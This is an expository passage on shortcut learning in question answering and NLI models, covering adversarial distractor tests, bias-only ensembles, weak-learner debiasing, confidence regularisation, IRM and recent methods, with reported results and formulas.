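In question answering, a model has to find an answer in a text instead of choosing among three labels, so shortcuts take a different form. Most research on these shortcuts concerns *extractive* question answering, where the answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in a given passage. The model picks the span's first and last words. The standard dataset is SQuAD, with 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers score an answer by exact match with the reference or by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

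In SQuAD, the sentence that shares the most words with the question often contains the answer. A model can therefore do well by matching words and picking a nearby name or number of the right type.

### Distractor sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested how much models depend on this by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph contained the answer, John Elway. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". BiDAF, a leading model, then answered "Jeff Dean".

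The AddSent procedure first replaces names, numbers, nouns and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, so that the sentence built from it can't answer the original question. It then chooses a fake answer of the right type and uses about 50 hand-written rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer. Up to five versions of each sentence remain, and AddSent uses whichever one makes the tested model do worst. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random. The resulting test sets are together called Adversarial SQuAD.

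The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4% on AddSent. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers that replaced right ones came from the added sentence. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, but mostly because AddSent counts the worst of several attempts. On AddOneSent, which does not, human F1 was 89.2%.

One remedy is to add distractors to the training data, which a program can do without crowdworkers. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF this way, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then changed the test by moving the distractor to the start of the paragraph and using a different list of fake answers. On this version the retrained model scored 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for the model trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, so the new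 data had replaced one shortcut with another. In response, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, varied both the position of the distractor and the fake answers.

A model trained on suitable examples can now do almost as well on AddSent as on ordinary SQuAD. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report 89.9% exact match on AddSent and 90.7% on SQuAD for a model of BERT's size. Distracting text remains a problem in other settings. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), adding adversarial passages to the text retrieved for a language model lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 35.1% to 24.6%.

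### Where product of experts over-corrects

Clark and colleagues wanted a model that resists distractors without having seen any in training. They began with product of experts, which assumes that the biased features and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. To see what happens when this assumption is false, they built an artificial version of MNLI called "Dependent".

Each hypothesis in the dataset has an extra token at the start and another at the end. In 80% of the examples, the final token is "0" and the first token names the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the final token is "1" and the first token is random. The bias-only model takes only the first token as input, so it can't distinguish the two cases. It should give the named label a probability of about 0.79 in both, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.79.

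The main model receives both tokens as input. When the final token is "1", the bias-only prediction is worthless but still enters the product, so the main model can reduce its training loss by learning to cancel it. To do this, it gives the named label too little probability. If the sentences contained no other evidence, full cancellation would require a probability of about 6% instead of 33%. Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5% for the named label in these examples. The main model still over-corrects at test time, when the bias-only model is no longer used.

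Their solution, the *learned-mixin*, lets the main model decide how much to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p̂(x) = softmax( log p(x) + g(x) · log b(x) )

Here p(x) is the main model's probabilities, b(x) is the bias-only model's, and softmax rescales the result so that it sums to one. The gate g(x) is

g(x) = softplus( w · h(x) ), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

and h(x) is the main model's last hidden layer and w a learned vector. Softplus is always positive, which prevents the gate from turning the bias around. At g = 1 the formula is product of experts, and at g = 0 the bias-only model has no influence. On the Dependent data the gate learned to do what it should: it was 0.00 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The average probability of the named label in the random cases was 34.5%, close to the correct third.

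Clark and colleagues also tried two simpler artificial biases. In "Indicator", the added token matches the correct label 80% of the time. In "Excluder", it matches only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules out one label. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test data where the token is random.

| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
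| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary, on data without the bias | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Reweighting does poorly on Excluder because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so all examples get nearly the same weight. The ensemble methods still work because they use the bias-only model's whole prediction, including the label it rules out.

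The gate also gives the main model a way to avoid debiasing altogether. It can learn the bias itself and set g(x) to zero, which turns the training back into ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

R = λ · H( softmax( g(x) · log b(x) ) )

H is entropy, which is highest when all answers have the same probability. This happens at g = 0, so the penalty pushes the gate open, with a strength set by λ.

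### Results on Adversarial SQuAD

For SQuAD, the bias-only model uses TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight, to score how similar each sentence is to the question. Every word in a sentence gets that sentence's score. A second, "filtered" version ignores pronouns and numbers. The main model is an updated BiDAF, and all figures are F1.

| Training | AddSent, filtered | SQuAD, filtered | AddSent, unfiltered | SQuAD, unfiltered |
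|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 80.6 | 42.7 | 80.5 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 78.6 | 44.4 | 78.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.3 | 80.4 | 42.0 | 80.5 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 | 48.3 | 74.1 |

The best model gained 9.3 points on AddSent and lost 4.7 on ordinary SQuAD, so debiasing raises average accuracy only if more than a third of the questions come with a distractor like AddSent's. With the milder AddOneSent, where the gain was 6.7 points, more than about two in five questions would need one.

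The learned-mixin did better than ordinary training only with the penalty. With the filtered bias-only model, the gate averaged 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

Clark and colleagues used knowledge of the test for both the penalty and the filter. They left out pronouns and numbers because Jia and Liang built the distractors in a way that never includes the question's pronouns or numbers. They also tuned λ on the test set, and the chosen values range from 0.005 on the artificial data to 2.0 on SQuAD, so a group with a new dataset could hardly guess the right one.

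Product of experts has no such setting. With the unfiltered bias-only model, it gained 1.9 points on AddSent and lost 2.4 on SQuAD, which shows what one can achieve by knowing only that models match words.

### What tuning on the test set can hide

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) examined the same practice on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images. Its makers split the data so that the usual answer to a type of question differs between the training and test sets. Clark and colleagues had raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.2% to 52.1%, their largest gain.

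Teney and colleagues noticed that answers common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa. They wrote a program that doesn't use the image and draws answers at random, favouring those rare in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 73% for the learned-mixin with penalty. A high score on such a test can therefore come from reversing the bias instead of ignoring it.

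They also tested a simple debiasing method at different strengths. Choosing the strength by its score on the whole test set favoured a model that was worse at answering questions. The best-scoring strength reached 55.4%, about four points more than a weaker setting. But the weaker setting did better on held-out training data (59.3% against 54.2%) and on the test questions that a program can't easily guess and whose answers aren't yes, no or a number (46.0% against 44.2%).

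The same could have happened on Adversarial SQuAD, where the distractor is always at the end of the paragraph. It would have been useful to test the learned-mixin on a second set with distractors in other places, like the one on which Jia and Liang's retrained model did poorly.

### Training without questions about places or people

Clark and colleagues built another test, TriviaQA-CP (for "changing priors"), from an existing trivia dataset. They sorted the questions into three groups: people, places and the rest. In one version they removed all questions about places from the training data and tested only on those questions, and in the other they did the same with questions about people. A model trained without places as answers may learn not to choose them. The bias-only model captures this tendency using only the type of each name in the passage, which an automatic tagger supplies.

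Each cell gives exact match on the held-out type of question, then on ordinary development data.

| Training | Places held out | People held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2 / 59.3 | 39.7 / 55.3 |
| Reweighting | 40.1 / 59.2 | 40.0 / 55.4 |
| Product of experts | 44.4 / 60.0 | 40.6 / 55.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 41.2 / 61.6 | 41.3 / 56.1 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 47.8 / 57.7 | 44.4 / 54.8 |

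These results are better evidence for debiasing than those on Adversarial SQuAD, because the test questions are ordinary trivia questions and the best model's gains come with a smaller loss of accuracy elsewhere. Product of experts, which needed no tuning, gained 3.2 points on places and lost nothing on the development data, but gained less than a point on people. Clark and colleagues suggest that the main model cannot easily distinguish people from organisations and other names, and so never learns a strong tendency to avoid people as answers.

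Building the bias-only model still required knowing that the type of name would change between training and use. A group that knew this might instead collect some questions about places.

### Several biases and six unfamiliar datasets

The passages and questions that users bring to a model usually haven't been selected to break a particular shortcut. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, tested debiasing on data of this kind. They trained BERT on one dataset and measured exact match on six others, including ones on biomedicine, school textbooks and film plots, without using any of the six to choose settings.

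They modelled four biases at once, each with its own bias-only model. The first model was given only the question word, such as "who" or "when". The second was given the passage without the question, and the third learned from only the sentence most similar to the question. The fourth was a small, shallow network meant to catch other simple patterns. For 62% of the questions in SQuAD, and 65% in Natural Questions, a dataset built from search queries, at least one of the four models answered correctly. Reducing the weight of all these examples would discard much of the training signal.

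Wu and colleagues therefore reduce the influence only of examples that all four models answer correctly. Each example gets a bias weight

F(x) = min over k of [ (1 − EM_k / EM_T) · β_k(x) ]

where β_k(x) is the probability that bias-only model k gives to the correct answer, or zero if its prediction is wrong. EM_k is that model's exact-match score on the dataset, and EM_T is the score of an ordinary model. The first factor protects the training signal when a bias is so common that it solves most of the dataset.

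The main model then learns to reproduce the ordinary model's probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. One version multiplies the loss on each example by 1 − F(x). The other makes the ordinary model's probabilities less confident as F(x) rises. The table shows the second version's results as percentage-point changes from ordinary training.

| Training dataset | Examples that all four bias-only models solve | Change on the same dataset | Average change on six others |
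|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2% | +1.29 | +2.36 |
| HotpotQA | 6.9% | +0.99 | +0.40 |
| TriviaQA | 6.2% | +0.85 | +0.82 |
| SQuAD | 3.4% | +0.15 | +0.76 |
| NewsQA | 1.0% | +0.14 | −0.10 |

Debiasing helped most on the most biased dataset and had no effect on the least biased one. Unlike the learned-mixin with penalty, it did not lower accuracy on the training dataset. When Wu and colleagues trained on all five datasets together, debiasing still added about a point. Modelling several biases mattered. With training on Natural Questions, an earlier method that targeted only word overlap gained 0.3 points on other datasets but lost 5.3 on Natural Questions itself, while debiased focal loss with all four biases gained 0.4 points on other datasets.

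Some of the improvement may come from distillation rather than debiasing. In the version that multiplies the loss, training on the correct answers instead of the ordinary model's probabilities lowered the average on the six datasets by 1.95 points, more than the 1.72 points this version had gained. Distillation helps training in general, so a distilled model without debiasing would be a fairer baseline than ordinary BERT.

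The results on one of the six datasets also suggest that such tests can't detect reliance on a shortcut when the shortcut works on the test data too. On RelationExtraction, the bias-only model for word overlap scored 57.6%, compared with 15% to 26% on the other five datasets, and debiasing on Natural Questions changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared question answering models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* and found that methods meant to increase robustness brought no significant improvement. In many cases, a model's in-distribution accuracy alone determined how well it did on out-of-distribution data.

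### Less reliance on a shortcut, lower scores elsewhere

Researchers can also measure a model's reliance on a shortcut directly. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) split SQuAD's validation questions into those where a shortcut works and those where it doesn't, and measured the gap in a model's accuracy between the two groups. They did this for seven shortcuts, such as assuming that the answer is short or close to words from the question. Some questions are harder for everyone, so they measured the same gap for human annotators.

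They then debiased BERT against six of the shortcuts, one at a time. The learned-mixin reduced the average gap from 4.7 points to 2.3, slightly below the human gap of 2.6. But accuracy on the harder group fell from 75.1% to 71.6%, and the gap narrowed because accuracy on the easier group fell even more. Simply repeating examples from the rarer group during training reduced the gap to 2.9 points and lowered accuracy on the harder group by less than a point.

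The learned-mixin lowered F1 by 5.3 points on average on three other question-answering datasets, with losses of up to 21 points on Natural Questions. Mikula and colleagues chose its settings for one shortcut and reused them for the rest, which probably made the results worse, but a group that could not tune each defence separately would have to do the same. Training with the learned-mixin also took six to ten times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning.

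By contrast, confidence regularisation, the single-bias method that Wu and colleagues had extended, raised F1 on the other datasets by 2.3 points on average but barely changed the gap. The version aimed at the shortcut of staying close to the question's words raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points, but the gap for that shortcut grew from 8.6 to 9.7. A method can therefore improve results on OOD data without removing the shortcut it targets.

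### Do OOD datasets detect shortcuts?

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked ten models trained on SQuAD in two ways. Five of the models were among the most downloaded question-answering models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The first ranking is by accuracy on an OOD dataset, and the second is by how much accuracy the models lose on SQuAD questions where a shortcut doesn't work, averaged over five shortcuts. If OOD accuracy reveals reliance on shortcuts, the two rankings should agree.

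They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tied ranks require a small correction. Ten models make 45 pairs. The counts below use the ranks that Štefánik and colleagues published and exclude ties.

| Test dataset | Tau | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order |
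|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 | 4 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 | 5 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 | 5 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 37 | 6 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 | 16 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 24 | 20 |

AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, is a different dataset from Adversarial SQuAD. The paper gives slightly higher values elsewhere for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78), but calculating from the published ranks gives the figures above.

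The ordinary SQuAD validation set, which is in-distribution, did better than two of the five OOD datasets. With only ten models, the differences among the top four rows are too small to mean much. But two unrelated rankings of ten models would produce a tau as far from zero as SearchQA's about a third of the time, so accuracy on SearchQA and Natural Questions revealed little or nothing about these shortcuts. Both datasets have unusual formats, and Štefánik and colleagues think accuracy on them may mainly reflect how well a model handles the format.

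The choice of dataset can change which model looks best. T5-large scored highest on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% where shortcuts failed, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA-large, which relied on shortcuts least.

To find out whether the datasets share biases, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each of them and measured its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts. The average fall in accuracy was 3.2% after training on SQuAD or Natural Questions, 3.1% for NewsQA and 2.8% for AdversarialQA, but 15.3% for TriviaQA and 16.2% for SearchQA. Much of TriviaQA's larger fall probably comes from answer length. In the earlier measurements by Mikula and colleagues, a model trained on TriviaQA did at least 43 points worse on one side of the answer-length split, compared with 11 points for a model trained on SQuAD.

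TriviaQA was thus the best of these datasets for detecting reliance on shortcuts, but nearly the worst for training a model to avoid them. A debiased model may therefore improve on another dataset without relying less on shortcuts, or fail to improve only because the shortcut works there too. Testing such a model requires measuring its reliance on the shortcut directly, as well as its accuracy on new data.

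Collecting or buying another dataset has the same weakness, since the new data can contain stronger versions of the old biases. A group can check for known biases before committing to a dataset by training a model on a sample and comparing its accuracy on examples where each shortcut works and on examples where the shortcut fails. Štefánik and colleagues trained each of their models in less than a day on a single graphics processor.

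## Debiasing when nobody has identified the bias

Every debiasing method described so far requires knowing which shortcuts to look for, as does checking a dataset for them. Researchers found the overlap and negation cues in MNLI by studying that dataset closely, and they would have to repeat the work for a new dataset. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) calls this analysis time-consuming and costly. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) says it may also require private details about how the annotators worked. Both papers propose using a deliberately weak model to find the biased examples instead.

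### Shortcuts come first

The proposal depends on the order in which a network learns. Utama and colleagues tested this by attaching a number, as an artificial cue, to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. Depending on the version of the dataset, the number encoded the correct label in 60% to 90% of these examples and a wrong label in the rest. As BERT trained, they measured its accuracy on two test sets, one where the number was always right and one where it was always wrong.

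Early in training, BERT scored 100% on examples where the number indicated the right answer and almost 0% on examples where it indicated a wrong one, so it was following the number and ignoring the sentences. It later learned to use the sentences. By the end of training on data where the number was right 90% of the time, it scored 97.1% on the first set of examples and 61.7% on the second.

A model that has barely begun training should therefore behave much like a bias-only model. A shortcut is probably enough to solve the examples it gets confidently right, and probably misleading on those it gets confidently wrong. Its predictions can replace those of the bias-only model in reweighting or product of experts, so nobody has to describe the shortcut. But an artificial cue like a number attached to a sentence is easier to learn than most real cues, so the method also needs to be tested on natural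 data.

### Three kinds of weak model

Utama and colleagues fine-tune a copy of BERT for three passes over 2,000 random MNLI examples, half a per cent of the training set. Stopping early on the full dataset works less well, because most predictions then have a probability of about 0.4, barely above chance. Repeating a small sample makes the model overconfident, which gives a clearer signal. They chose the sample size and number of passes so that the model got 60% to 70% of unseen training examples right and gave over 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. They made this choice using only training data, without any knowledge of HANS.

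A single weak model picks up both known biases, word overlap and hypothesis cues. Ten such models, each trained on a different sample, got 79% to 85% right on MNLI examples that word overlap alone can solve, and 56% to 59% on the rest. They got 72% to 77% right on examples that hypothesis cues alone can solve, and 48% to 50% on the rest.

Sanh and colleagues train their weak model on all of MNLI but make it too small to learn the task well. TinyBERT has 4 million parameters, compared to BERT's 110 million, and scores 67% on MNLI. On HANS it is right 99.8% of the time where the overlap shortcut works and 0.4% of the time where it fails. They also read the 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT is most confidently wrong. In 43% of these it predicts contradiction for a hypothesis containing a negation word, and in another 43% it predicts entailment for sentence pairs sharing five or more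 words. They then freeze TinyBERT and train BERT with product of experts.

A separate weak model may be unnecessary. BERT's lower layers mainly encode words and syntax, so Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, attach a small classifier to the third of its twelve layers and train both together. The two models affect each other in three ways:

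- If the small classifier gives the correct label a probability p_B above 0.8, the example's weight in the main model's loss is 1 − p_B. Otherwise the example keeps its full weight.
- If the main model gives the correct label a probability p_M below 0.5, the example's weight in the small classifier's loss is p_M. This keeps the small classifier on easy examples.
- During training, the method adds random noise to the third layer's output, with the most noise on the words that the small classifier relies on most. The later layers then find these words less useful.

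The weights matter most. Removing the first rule cut accuracy on HANS from 71.2% to 62.8%, close to that of ordinary BERT. Accuracy fell to 64.6% without the second rule and to 68.6% without the noise.

The table compares the three versions on BERT. It includes later runs that tested a weak learner and a known-bias method in the same set-up, from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025). Figures are accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five or six training runs where published.

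| Experiment | Training | Source of the bias signal | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Reweighting | BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 81.4 | 68.6 |
| | Product of experts | BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Ordinary | none | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 62.4 |
| | Product of experts | TinyBERT | 81.4 ± 0.4 | 68.8 |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | Reweighting and noise | BERT's third layer | 83.2 ± 0.1 | 71.2 ± 0.2 |
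| Korakakis and colleagues | Ordinary | none | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 1.3 |
| | Product of experts | known bias | 83.8 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 1.5 |
| | Weak learner | TinyBERT | 83.8 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.3 |

Debiasing with a weak model works about as well on HANS as debiasing with a bias-only model designed for the purpose. The differences among the debiased models mean little because the scores vary so much. For their product of experts, Sanh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 8.1 points on the half of HANS where the shortcut works and 5.9 on the other half.

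Ghaddar and colleagues chose their settings on the OOD test sets, so their tuning used knowledge of the bias even though their training did not. They limited this advantage by using the same settings for three tasks.

### The cost in in-distribution accuracy

All the self-debiased models in the table lose accuracy on MNLI, by about one to almost four points. A weak model solves many examples, some through several different cues and some through real evidence, and the main model learns little from any of these examples.

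The loss can be larger on other tasks, such as QQP, where the model must decide whether two questions are duplicates. Product of experts with a briefly trained weak model lowered F1 on QQP's duplicate pairs from 87.9 to 77.4, compared with 84.3 when the researchers specified the bias. It also raised F1 on non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.4 on PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs that share most of their words but are usually not duplicates.

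The trade-off was worse in question answering. With TinyBERT as the weak model, BERT's F1 fell from 88.7 to 83.1 on SQuAD and rose by only one point, to 54.9, on AddSent. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had learned useful information about the task, and that training therefore did less to teach this information to the main model.

The weak model's size also matters. When Sanh and colleagues used a weak model with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the half of HANS where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but only 3% on the other half and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. It had apparently learned the shortcut in reverse, much as BERT did when He and colleagues deleted every example that a bag-of-words model could solve.

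Both groups recovered some accuracy by restoring part of the ordinary training signal. Utama and colleagues make the weak model's predictions gradually less confident during training, which they call annealing. With product of experts, this raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered it on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. When they used reweighting on QQP and let the weak model's influence fall to zero by the end, the gain on PAWS disappeared, so a model can still learn shortcuts late in training. Sanh and colleagues add the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3, which raised accuracy on MNLI from 81.4% to 83.3% but lowered it on HANS from 68.8% to 67.9%. The combined loss beat product of experts alone on both SQuAD and AddSent.

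### Confidence regularisation

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) had already proposed confidence regularisation, which Wu and colleagues extended to several biases. The method leaves the weight of biased examples unchanged, so the model keeps learning from them, but trains it to make less confident predictions on them.

The main model again learns to reproduce flattened probabilities from an ordinary BERT, the teacher. If p̂ stands for the teacher's probabilities and β for the bias-only model's probability of the correct label, the target for label j is

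S(p̂, β)_j = p̂_j^(1−β) / Σ_k p̂_k^(1−β)

At β = 0, the teacher's probabilities stay as they are, and at β = 1, all labels become equally likely. Suppose the teacher gives 0.90 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. If the bias-only model is fairly sure of the right answer (β = 0.8), the targets become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, so the model still learns from this biased example that contradiction is the most likely label. At β = 0.1, the targets are 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06.

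In the first experiments, the bias-only model used hand-made overlap features. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%, while accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% (± 1.1) to 69.1% (± 1.2). Product of experts with the same features reached 69.2% (± 2.6) on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. With distillation but no flattening, the main model scored 64.4% on HANS, so distillation alone accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points gained.

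When Utama and colleagues later took β from a model trained on 2,000 examples, confidence regularisation scored 83.9% on MNLI and 67.7% on HANS. Its MNLI score fell less than those of their other two methods, but its HANS score also rose about a point less.

Confidence regularisation works poorly when most of the dataset is biased. Overlap features alone solve almost 80% of QQP, and the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. The targets for most of QQP are nearly uniform as a result, so the model learns little from them. On PAWS, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on non-duplicates only from 9.8% to 19.8%, while product of experts raised it to 49.9%. However, product of experts lowered accuracy on duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularisation lowered it only to 91.0%.

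A small amount of new data helped here. After Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS examples to the training set, confidence regularisation scored 77.1% on the remaining PAWS examples, compared with 71.6% for ordinary BERT.

### Biased, difficult or mislabelled

A weak model can fail on an example because a shortcut misleads it, because the example is difficult or because the label is wrong. The training methods can't distinguish these cases, so they increase the influence of all three. Suppose that 3% of MNLI's labels were wrong and TinyBERT failed on all of those examples. If training then used only the 33% of examples that TinyBERT gets wrong, about 9% of them would have wrong labels.

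Sanh and colleagues found some support for this concern. They placed TinyBERT's confident errors on a map of the dataset that sorts examples by how a model's predictions change during training. The errors fell in the "hard-to-learn" region, which earlier research had found to contain many mislabelled examples. One of the errors they use to illustrate negation bias has a doubtful label. The premise is "What explains the stunning logical inconsistencies and misrepresentations in this book?", and the hypothesis is "Nothing can explain the stunning logical inconsistencies in this book." MNLI labels this entailment, but asking a question doesn't imply that it has no answer.

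*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) found that annotators agreed much less on the SNLI examples where hypothesis cues mislead than on other examples. Models' lower accuracy on such examples is therefore probably due in part to difficulty or noise.

Weak models also solve some examples that no simple cue explains, such as Ghaddar and colleagues' pair "well his knees were bothering him yeah" and "He was in tip-top condition". Their small classifier gave the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.77 when it learned equally from all examples, but about zero when it learned mainly from easy ones. Training it this way therefore addresses the problem at least in part.

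The gains on HANS suggest that a weak model's errors include many genuine counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, but they don't show whether the extra weight on difficult and mislabelled examples does harm elsewhere. Results on ordinary data are more useful evidence for that.

Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested it on four other NLI datasets, without tuning for any of them. With the briefly trained weak model, accuracy rose by 3.0 points on SICK and by 0.4 or 0.5 on the other three. With hand-made overlap features instead, it rose by more than a point on two datasets and fell by about half a point on the other two. Debiasing without targeting a single bias may therefore be safer, but most of these changes are small and the researchers give no spread.

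Other results are less favourable. Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI and tuned on each target dataset, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had. Product of experts gained more than four points on SciTail and SPR but lost six on the GLUE diagnostic set, which was built to avoid hypothesis cues. On GLUE-X, a collection of out-of-domain tests for six language tasks, Korakakis and colleagues measured an average of 69.5% for the weak-learner method and 69.3% for ordinary training, although the same method had gained more than nine points on HANS.

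### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for shortcuts by comparing groups of training data, called environments. If a cue is more reliable in one environment than in another, it is probably not part of the task. The training loss is

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w=1} R_e(w · Φ)‖² ]

where Φ is the model, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's output scores. The second term penalises the model if making it more or less confident would reduce its loss in one of the environments. Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that follows the cue with 80% confidence is too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. Evidence that is equally reliable everywhere incurs none.

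Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on increasingly realistic versions of NLI. The table gives results on test examples where the cue points to a wrong label.

| Training data | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial task with single letters | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SNLI with an artificial cue | 79.2 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.7 |
| SNLI, hypothesis cues | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| MNLI, word overlap (F1) | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

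The advantage shrinks as the data becomes more natural. On SNLI with real hypothesis cues, IRM also lost six points where the cue helps and about two where there is no clear cue, and it did worse than ordinary training on HANS. When the researchers reduced the dataset to vary the strength and frequency of the bias, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

Creating environments with different amounts of natural bias required sorting the examples with a bias-only model, so IRM still depended on identifying the bias in these experiments. It could avoid this only if the data already came from sources in which the shortcut's reliability differed.

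Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, got much better results on other kinds of text classification. They created shortcuts in three ways in each of three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots). When they reversed the shortcut at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points, but it lost 2 to 12 points on in-distribution data. They also tested a natural correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the reversed data rose from 43% to 79%.

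These results clarify when IRM works, but they don't overturn the earlier ones. The researchers still knew each shortcut and divided the data so that its strength varied. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, whereas Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT. In another test, they inserted actors' names into film reviews as a cue for sentiment. A strong penalty reduced the average accuracy lost to misleading names from 18.6 points to 4.9 but lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. With a weaker penalty, that loss was 14.6 points and overall accuracy was 74.5%.

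### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to keep more of the training signal. In interpolated learning, Korakakis and colleagues still use TinyBERT to divide the training data into examples it gets right, the majority, and examples it gets wrong, the minority. For each majority example x_i, they pick a random minority example x_j with the same label and mix BERT's internal representations of the two:

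z_i = (1 − λ) · f(x_i) + λ · f(x_j), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5

The classifier then learns to predict the shared label from the mixture z_i. An entailment pair with high word overlap might take on some features of one with little overlap, which makes overlap a less reliable cue. The majority example keeps its full weight in the loss.

This method largely avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy on ordinary test data and generalisation. With it, BERT scored 84.6% (± 0.5) on MNLI, compared with 84.9% for ordinary training, and 75.6% (± 0.7) on HANS. It also gained 3.1 points on average on GLUE-X, compared with 0.2 for the older weak-learner method. The GLUE-X result is stronger because those tests don't target one known shortcut. Mislabelled examples may still be a problem, since a minority example with the wrong label mixes in features of another class.

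Divergence-based regularisation works on individual words. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) finds the three words in each example that most affect an ordinary model's prediction. A small network predicts the label from those words alone, and the more confident it is, the more often *DBR* masks them during training. An extra loss term trains the main model to make similar predictions whether or not those words are masked.

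The model kept BERT's 84.5% on MNLI and scored 68.6% on HANS, about the same as confidence regularisation in 2020. Its small network also correctly predicted 97% of the labels in a sample of MNLI training examples, far more than shortcuts alone should allow. The network probably had access to real evidence too, because BERT's representation of a word carries information about the rest of the text.

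In *UNMASK*, a language model looks for shortcuts and describes them in a form people can read. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the language model training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. The system then tests the patterns in stages:

1. It runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a second part held back for checking.
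2. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a different language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

On MNLI, the statistical tests left ten patterns, including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It was strongly associated with its label, but neither model relied on it, so debiasing based on statistics alone would have targeted it unnecessarily.

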